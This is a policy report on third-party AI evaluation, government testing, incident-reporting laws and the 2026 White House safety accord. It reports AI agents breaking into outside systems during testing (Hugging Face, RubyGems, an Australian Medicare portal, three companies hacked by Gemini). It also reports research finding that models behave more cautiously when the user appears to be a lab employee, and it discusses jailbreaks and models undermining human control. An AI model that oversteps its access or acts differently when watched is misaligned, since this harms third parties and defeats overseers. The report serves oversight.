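Even a fully independent evaluator with excellent access can learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that companies have promised access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. He thinks auditors mainly need to talk to people, which makes the limits on staff conversations at OpenAI look worse.

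An audit team also needs the right specialists. Chiodo argues that nobody can audit the work of a developer role that has no counterpart on the audit team. Apollo's six people will spend about two person-years at OpenAI, which may be enough to examine a few claims but not the whole company.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a good answer to this problem by proposing that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine human control during internal use. A single log entry clearly showing such an attempt could disprove the claim, while thousands of entries without one would only make it more likely to be true. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

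Another difficulty is that models may behave differently for evaluators than for other users. In August 2026 Transluce found that leading models' behaviour changed with the user's apparent identity, even when the task stayed the same. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI labs. An evaluator who uses a company laptop and a company account may look like one of those people. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

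Evaluators disagree on what to do about this. Chiodo wants to sample a model's behaviour when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both methods are probably necessary, since samples of ordinary use help check whether a model behaves better under test, and deliberate tests can cover situations that haven't come up yet.

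### Whether companies act on the findings

Even an independent, well-designed and correct evaluation may not change anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, examines how often companies respond to evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

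Casper and colleagues classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be credible safety hazards by the standards of AI companies' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met their preset criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a public statement in which the company described a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such specific and proportionate response for 154 of the 179 (86%).

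The true share of serious problems that companies fixed is probably higher than 14%, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced a new filter without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Confidential reports and private conversations would not appear in the study either, and the researchers had to judge which responses were proportionate.

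The figure is still worrying for anyone who relies on these evaluations. A hospital that reads about a dangerous flaw in a model, for example, usually can't find out whether the provider fixed it. Providers could remove most of the doubt by publishing a short reply to each serious finding, saying what they changed or why they changed nothing.

Casper signed the September letter and favours stronger oversight, but other researchers can check the study's count against public documents. The study also recommends formal rules for responding to findings and verifying fixes, modelled on those in industries such as aviation and medicine. Evaluators can't count on governments to step in when a company does nothing. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those led to binding action.

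## Government testing and legal duties to disclose

Governments can test models and require companies to report what goes wrong. In the United States, testing depends on companies' consent, and the clearest reporting duties come from individual states. The European Union has stronger formal powers, but it has only held them since August 2026.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the Commerce Department body that reviewed Fable 5's safeguards in June, tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had reached theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Meta was not among these five companies.

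The agreements cover tests before and after release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI looks for abilities and risks that matter to national security. Experts from other agencies can participate, and some of the work can take place in classified facilities.

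Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with weakened safeguards or none. Testers need the finished product to learn how hard its safeguards are to bypass. That matters more to someone deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak than the results of testing the other versions.

Under these agreements, a bad test result can't block a model's release. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so if testing showed that a model could help someone build a weapon, the company could delay the launch, strengthen the filters or go ahead. The company would still have a reason to take the result seriously, because the department that houses CAISI used export controls against Fable 5 in June. But the department imposed those controls under separate legal powers, which it could also use against a company that had never signed an agreement.

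### Early access under the executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added a second route for "covered frontier models", which are selected for their hacking abilities. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring these abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, and a developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of early access.

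*Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump had called off a signing ceremony in May because he didn't want to endanger the US lead over China. The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a company could apparently offer a week and still take part.

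Thirty days is enough for a serious test. Twenty people working full time could put in about 3,400 hours, comparable to all the testing of Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The extra 60 days would mainly have let the developer fix what the testers found and let the testers check the fix.

The order covers only hacking. A model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI might test it under its own agreement. The White House stressed the limits in a social media post that O'Brien quotes: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The text the White House published also states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

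Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, liked its voluntary design but told O'Brien that its vague criteria gave the NSA director too much discretion. He feared the government could "weaponize" the process against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Ten days later the government restricted Fable 5 and barely explained why. It used different powers, but the episode makes his concern about unexplained decisions look reasonable.

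### How much of the testing needs to be secret

On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had finalised the voluntary AI safety tests, but gave no immediate details of what they measured or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

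The day before, 28 organisations had asked the president to release the framework. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), has signatories as far apart politically as Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen. They argue that a government with early access to powerful models may gain the power to deny the public access to them, so people should know the rules it follows. They also warn that showing the framework only to the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see it before writing its own rules.

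The signatories accept that some parts may need to stay secret, and there are good reasons for this. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if it wanted to stay below the threshold. A hostile government could learn which attacks US agencies find hardest to stop. Attackers could also use the results to identify a model worth stealing.

These reasons don't apply to most of what the letter asks for. The government could publish who runs the tests, how long they usually take, what a company must hand over and how it can challenge a decision, without revealing any test questions. It could also publish how many models were tested and how many companies changed something as a result. This last figure would help show whether voluntary testing makes models safer.

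### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute works on similar terms. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without legal power to demand a model or block a release, so it too relied on companies for access. It studies some questions beyond national security, such as how chatbots influence people's political views.

The institute's record suggests that government testers can safely publish a fair amount. In late 2024, the institute and its US counterpart released joint results for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1. In a December 2025 report on trends, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. This warning is useful to customers, but it doesn't help a hospital decide which company's model to buy.

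British and American government testers, like private evaluators, have some reason to be tactful in public if they want access to a company's next model.

### What the European Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to compel providers of general-purpose models to cooperate. Acting through its AI Office, it can use these powers under the EU AI Act:

- **Information (Article 91):** it can require a provider to hand over documents and answer questions.
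- **Evaluation (Article 92):** if the answers are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through a programming interface or by other means, including the source code.
- **Measures (Article 93):** it can ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
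- **Fines (Article 101):** it can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act uses the word "request" even for a recall, but a provider that does not comply can be fined. A provider with $40 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

These powers address the main weakness of CAISI's agreements, since a provider can't decline to be tested. But Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider facing a restriction could say it had fixed the problem or replaced the model. The Commission would then have to investigate again.

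The Commission may not have the staff to evaluate models often. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In June the Commission said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). This makes the power to appoint outside experts important. The Commission could hire a firm that already knows how to jailbreak models, and the provider would have no say in the choice.

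### The scientific panel

The European Commission also appointed 60 independent experts to a standing scientific panel on 1 June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They advise the AI Office on how to evaluate models and on which ones carry the greatest risks.

The panel's most important power is the "qualified alert" under Article 90, which it can send to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The Commission can then use any of its powers, including its power to evaluate the model. If the panel needs information from a provider for its work, it can also ask the Commission to demand it.

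An alert depends on risk, so it can be issued before anyone has been harmed. Suppose a finder has a universal jailbreak that gets weapons advice from four companies' models, and none of the companies has fixed it. If the finder convinced the panel that the danger was real, an alert could lead to an official test of all four. This is the closest thing in the EU Act to a public route for reporting a serious flaw, although the Act gives the finder no right to a hearing or a reply.

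The panel has some of what a public evaluation board would need. Its members must be independent of AI providers, and many know the subject very well. They include Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. The European Commission publishes their declarations of interest on its *AI Scientific Panel* page. These declarations matter because Apollo is now assessing OpenAI from the inside. An alert about an OpenAI model would be more convincing if Hobbhahn took no part in it.

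But a board that protected the public would also need to test models on its own initiative, publish its findings and get an answer from the company. The panel can't order access to a model, and its members sign confidentiality declarations. The Act doesn't require the Commission to act on an alert or publish it. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control, so it is already dealing with urgent questions, but a bank would learn little from it about a particular model.

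The Commission could make the panel work more like a public board without changing the law. It could publish a summary of each alert and its response once the danger had passed. It could also appoint panel members to carry out evaluations, which Article 92 allows.

### What the law requires companies to report

Government testing reveals only what the testers look for, while reporting laws make companies disclose problems they discover themselves. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act sets a general duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for providers that sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, but Meta declined in 2025.

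| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see it? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | No, but the office publishes anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation |
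| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Not the report itself; the office issues annual reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | 72 hours | State authorities | Not automatically | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
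| EU code of practice | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The same | No | None of its own |

The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

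The state fines are small for companies of this size. A provider with $40 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes. The bad publicity from a state lawsuit would probably cost it more than the fine.

The Commission has tried to reassure companies that fear a report will count against them in court. Its reporting template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may help a company with the regulator, but it doesn't stop an injured person from suing.

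### Whether a company must report a jailbreak

The three state laws almost certainly don't require a company to report a jailbreak that has harmed nobody. They define a critical safety incident identically, and three of its four categories require actual harm, according to the legal research group LawAI. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A jailbreak doesn't fit this category because it involves a user tricking the model.

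If someone used a jailbroken chatbot to make a poison and killed ten people, the company might have no duty under California's SB 53 to tell the state that its model had helped. The law's definition of a reportable incident covers deaths that result from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from a loss of control over the model, and neither happened in this example. The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", but this requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

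EU law would probably cover the poisoning. According to DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. But EU law also requires harm, so an unused jailbreak is not a serious incident.

Companies may still have to tell the AI Office about some jailbreaks indirectly. Signatories of the code write a safety report for each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They promise to update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could undermine it if the company had relied on its filters to keep the risk low. But the company itself would judge whether the jailbreak had done so, and could decide that its explanation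 still held after a quick repair.

SB 53 can also apply to flaws indirectly, because large developers must publish a safety framework and the state can fine them for not following it. If a company promised in its framework to fix severe jailbreaks within 30 days, missing that deadline could be a violation, though companies can avoid this risk by promising less.

California must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Someone who finds a flaw could use this route, but only for the same narrow list of incidents. A working weapons jailbreak that has harmed no one would not qualify.

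There are reasonable arguments for limiting the duty to incidents. A death or a power cut is easier to define than a dangerous flaw, and companies that receive hundreds of similar jailbreaks could overwhelm a small state office with reports. LawAI argues for incident reporting because real events help settle disagreements about AI and prepare governments for what comes next. A serious near miss could do the same without anyone being hurt.

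Legislators could avoid most of the excess reports by limiting the duty to severe flaws. A company might have to report any universal jailbreak that gets a model to give detailed help with weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure, along with any severe flaw it hasn't fixed within a month. This would require an agreed severity scale. The scale for hacking is still a draft, and there is none for biology.

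The code of practice does more for outside testers than for the reporting of flaws. Signatories promise some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and promise not to retaliate against them for good-faith testing or for publishing their findings. A signatory can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These terms are much better than those of the biology bounties, but they protect evaluators the company has accepted, so a volunteer who finds a jailbreak by chance may not qualify.

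### What companies disclosed in 2026

In 2026, several companies had to decide whether to report incidents that were borderline under these laws. Their models had reached other organisations' computer systems during tests or training. Some companies took much longer than others to tell anyone.

The most serious known case at OpenAI was the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI disclosed it publicly the same month and reported it to the EU's AI Office. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI later published a technical report and let METR investigate.

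An earlier incident took much longer to become public. In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a public software registry. *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the registry's operator, Ruby Central, suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. Outside researchers publicly linked the activity to OpenAI in September, and *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the company was looking into their findings. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said they were doing harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

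OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems with the AI Office, a Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv. It also didn't report a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. That interpretation may well be legally correct, since the Act leaves the threshold unclear, but it left the people who ran RubyGems without an explanation for four months.

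After OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the Australian government. It then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A 72-hour deadline is meant to prevent this kind of delay, because without one a company can keep extending its investigation before it reports.

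Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems while an outside lab was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google disclosed this publicly only after nearly two months, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, and that Meta has also disclosed a test incident. Anthropic disclosed its first three cases within days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and published a detailed report on them.

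Companies that disclosed early gave other developers a chance to check their own test environments. But outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies did not disclose. Journalists or independent researchers forced two of the disclosures above, which suggests that voluntary reporting misses some incidents. In September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such behaviour faster.

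Fischer and Presta point out that none of these incidents has clearly met the definition in the state laws. They also doubt that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies, because prosecutors would have to prove that someone intended the unauthorised access. A finder who deliberately tests a company's model may therefore face more risk under that law than the company does when its model accidentally breaks into someone else's computer.

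### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is now looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

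Formal proceedings had not begun by early December, though some news reports already call these inquiries investigations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission answered that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It also wants to know whether the models breached any EU-based organisations.

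The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development activity that takes place before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but a company can argue that it never meant to test its model on Hugging Face. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. On this view, an unreleased model could do real damage before most of the rules apply to it.

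The Commission reads the Act differently. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. This makes sense for a law about dangerous models, because a model that breaks into another company's servers does the same damage whether or not customers can buy it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Maarten Herbosch argues that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face attack, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. He sits on the Commission's scientific panel, so the AI Office can ask for his advice on the question.

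The Commission's published guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding. If the Commission fines either company, the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which could then rule on how far the research exemption goes. Until they do, a provider whose unreleased model breaks into a European hospital's network without disrupting care can argue that it doesn't have to tell the AI Office.

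## External auditors and board committees

No US federal law requires AI companies to have their safety measures audited, but six of them promised to arrange audits themselves in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their leaders and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The text is about a page long and is available from the American Presidency Project. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord applies to the models companies sell now.

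### The four layers

The signatories agreed that every company training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the agreement's wording.

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that the models don't hack into other systems.
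2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

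Banks and other large companies have long checked their accounts in much the same way. This arrangement lets the people who check the controls report to the directors without going through the executives who want to launch the product.

### Who signed and who stayed out

Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to other companies' models, so if a hospital uses Claude through Amazon, the accord covers Anthropic's controls but not Amazon's.

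Zuckerberg came up with the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. He circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape it. The companies therefore largely wrote the terms they now have to meet. This helps explain why six competitors agreed so quickly and why Stan found no penalties in the text.

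### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until the White House published a set on 3 December. They came out of a meeting between the six companies and the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
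|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for those controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

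The order of these steps is a little awkward. Each company has to hire its auditor up to a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. The board committee may then meet on the day the standards are due, when the auditor has probably had no time to test anything. At that first meeting, the committee can review whether the company has set up the layers, but probably not whether they work.

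The list has no deadline for finishing the audits, fixing what the auditors find, or publishing any of it. The committee meeting is only an aim.

None of the six companies seems to have named an auditor specifically for the accord by early December. Anthropic and OpenAI might argue that their existing embedded evaluators meet the requirement, since the September text allows an "auditor or evaluator". But the December list specifies an auditor, and METR, one of those evaluators, has said it never meant to claim that role.

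### One finding, layer by layer

Suppose a researcher emails one of the six companies a universal jailbreak that gets its model to give detailed advice on making a pathogen. The company's internal controls should cover this, because biosecurity is one of the areas the accord names. But the staff who handle the report might block only the exact prompt and record the problem as fixed, even though close variations still work.

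The internal team could catch this by trying the variations. However, its job is to check that the controls work as the company intended. If the company intended its filter to stop 95% of the attacks in a standard test, and the filter still does, one working jailbreak doesn't mean the control has failed. An external auditor also checks the controls against the company's intentions, so it could confirm that every control works as intended even if the company's targets are too low.

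The auditor may also never see the report, because auditors usually examine a sample. If a company had mishandled ten of 1,000 reports, an auditor who read 40 at random would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Reading every report graded as severe would be better, but the company assigns the grades and could grade a serious report too low.

If the auditor finds the problem, the company can dispute it or argue that it falls outside the agreed scope. Under the four layers, the only way to settle such a dispute is to take it to the board committee. The committee must make sure the company fixes identified problems, which is the strongest promise in the accord. But it has no deadline, and a committee that meets every three months might hear about the jailbreak long after attackers do. The four layers also don't mention delaying a release or warning customers.

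A researcher whose email goes unanswered can't appeal to the committee, because it receives reports only from staff and from the auditors the company has hired. Since 2002, US law has dealt with a similar problem in accounting by requiring the audit committees of listed companies to maintain a procedure for receiving complaints about the accounts. A company could give its new committee an address for unanswered flaw reports at very little cost.

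Executives can also ignore warnings from inside their company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Having the internal team report directly to independent directors is a sensible response. But OpenAI has had a board safety committee since 2024, so having a committee doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on a warning.

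### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so stricter qualification requirements would probably bring it business. But the wording of the third layer supports her objection.

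An accounting firm could check the company's records, while a technical evaluator could test the model. Either would satisfy the accord, so a company could choose whichever was less likely to embarrass it. Desai thinks both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither alone qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. The same firm could also help a company design its controls and then audit them.

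An audit with a narrow scope can give false comfort even when nobody is dishonest. Under Facebook's earlier settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the accounting firm PwC regularly assessed the company's privacy programme. PwC reported that the privacy controls worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, in late 2015, Facebook learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about its users. The incident later became a major privacy scandal.

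Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties to the company, independent review of their work, and reports that state what they left out. The signatories could adopt much of this without waiting for a new standard, since AEF-1 already has rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest. Accountants are also moving towards technical testing. The AICPA (the US accountants' professional body) and the company behind AIUC-1 now offer a SOC 2 examination together with quarterly tests of AI agents.

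It would also help if the board committee hired the auditor. The accord lets the company decide who does this, so the executives whose controls are under review could choose the auditor and agree on the scope. For financial audits of listed companies, US law makes the board's audit committee responsible for hiring the auditor.

### Independent directors

Even directors who are independent of a company's managers aren't fully independent of the company. US stock exchanges generally treat directors as independent if they don't work for the company, haven't done so recently and have no significant business with it. They may still own its shares, and they normally have a duty to act in its interests. A director who delays a profitable model because it might harm people outside the company may also be serving the company's interests, but shareholders could disagree.

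Shareholders also elect the directors. Google's two founders control most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, and Zuckerberg controls most of them at Meta. The members of Meta's new committee could therefore owe their seats to the executive whose decisions they have to check.

Meta has had a stronger version of this arrangement for years, though for privacy. The FTC's 2019 order, which followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, required Facebook to have an independent privacy committee on its board and an outside assessor who reported to it. These resemble the third and fourth layers of the accord, but under the order, an independent nominating committee chose the privacy committee's members, and only a supermajority vote could remove them. The FTC could approve or remove the assessor, who wasn't allowed to rely mainly on what managers said. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of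 breaking the order, citing gaps the assessor had found in its privacy programme. The assessor's findings mattered because a regulator read them, and the accord gives no one outside the company that role.

### Existing boards and trusts

Several AI companies already have, or once had, a body meant to restrain them. The table compares these with the accord's committee.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can it stop a release? | What it publishes |
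|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee under the accord | The company's board | Reports from staff and auditors | Not mentioned | Nothing required |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | Safety evaluations of major models | Yes | Very little |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its existing trustees | Advance notice of major company decisions | Only indirectly, by choosing directors | No regular reports |
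| Meta's Oversight Board | Its own members and trustees | Disputes over posts on Meta's platforms | No | Its decisions and reasons |
| Google's 2019 ethics council | Google | Nothing, because it never met | No | Nothing |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power. It belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and it can make OpenAI hold back a model until it deals with a safety problem. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, which gives him some distance from the company's commercial decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the other members sat on both boards. In an interview soon afterwards, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, so outsiders can't tell whether it has never needed to use its power or has been reluctant to.

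Anthropic's trust is more independent but has less direct control. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 to eventually choose a majority of the company's directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. If those directors make up the accord's committee, it will be more independent than one a controlling shareholder could replace. But the trustees can't veto a model. To stop a launch, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which would probably take longer than the launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

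Formal power can be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. A committee that blocked an important model's release could face similar pressure, particularly if it couldn't explain its reasons in public.

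Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council illustrates how little protection an advisory body has. Google announced the council, with eight outside members, on 26 March 2019. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, before its first meeting. The dispute was about membership, but Google could have closed the council just as easily over an unwelcome recommendation.

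Meta's Oversight Board has lasted longer and publishes far more. It reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, and Meta has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. It has no say over the release of Meta's AI models. Still, the board is evidence that a company can let an outside body publish detailed criticism without shutting that body down, at least when the decisions under review are fairly small.

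### A board for several companies

No board seems to both evaluate models from several providers and have the power to stop their release. Microsoft and OpenAI came closest with a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve their use of OpenAI's most capable models. It covered only one developer's models, and Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the board approved it. The European Commission can restrict models from any provider, but it is a regulator and has held that power only since August.

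Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump suggested something broader on the day of the signing, with about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The task force that set the December deadlines now does some of this work, but its leaders are government officials, not independent evaluators. The accord gives them no authority to stop a release, so the government would have to use other powers to do that, as it did with Fable 5.

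The companies couldn't easily create such a board by themselves. If competitors agreed that a joint committee could delay one another's products, they might break competition law, even if safety was their only motive. A board with authority from Congress would avoid that problem and could demand the same evidence from every company, including those that didn't sign.

### The case for voluntary terms

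The best argument for the accord is speed. If the companies keep to the December deadlines, all six will have external auditors about three months after signing, while Illinois's annual audit requirement, the first in any state law, doesn't begin until 2028. Early audits could also show legislators which checks find real problems and which only produce paperwork. The signatories left room for legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

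Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei also called it a start. The administration seems less interested in going further. The vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu took to mean that he considered the job done. If Congress agrees, the accord could delay the law it was supposed to prepare for.

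Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignores it faces no penalty under its terms. The company might still be penalized under ordinary consumer law, because the FTC can act against companies that mislead the public. Advertising an independent audit that never happened would be a real legal risk, though a company that hired a friendly auditor, agreed to a narrow scope and described the result accurately would probably be safe.

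## Proposals for accrediting and paying evaluators

The White House accord lets each company choose its auditor and decide what the auditor examines. Several proposals from 2026 would take some of these decisions away from the companies. Any scheme has to specify who approves evaluators, who assigns them, who pays them, what standard they apply, who reads their reports and what happens after an unfavorable one.

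The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a federal clearinghouse for AI evaluation that would accredit auditing firms, help fund them through a fee that companies opt into, and decide which firm audits which developer. This is a different idea from a clearinghouse for jailbreak reports.

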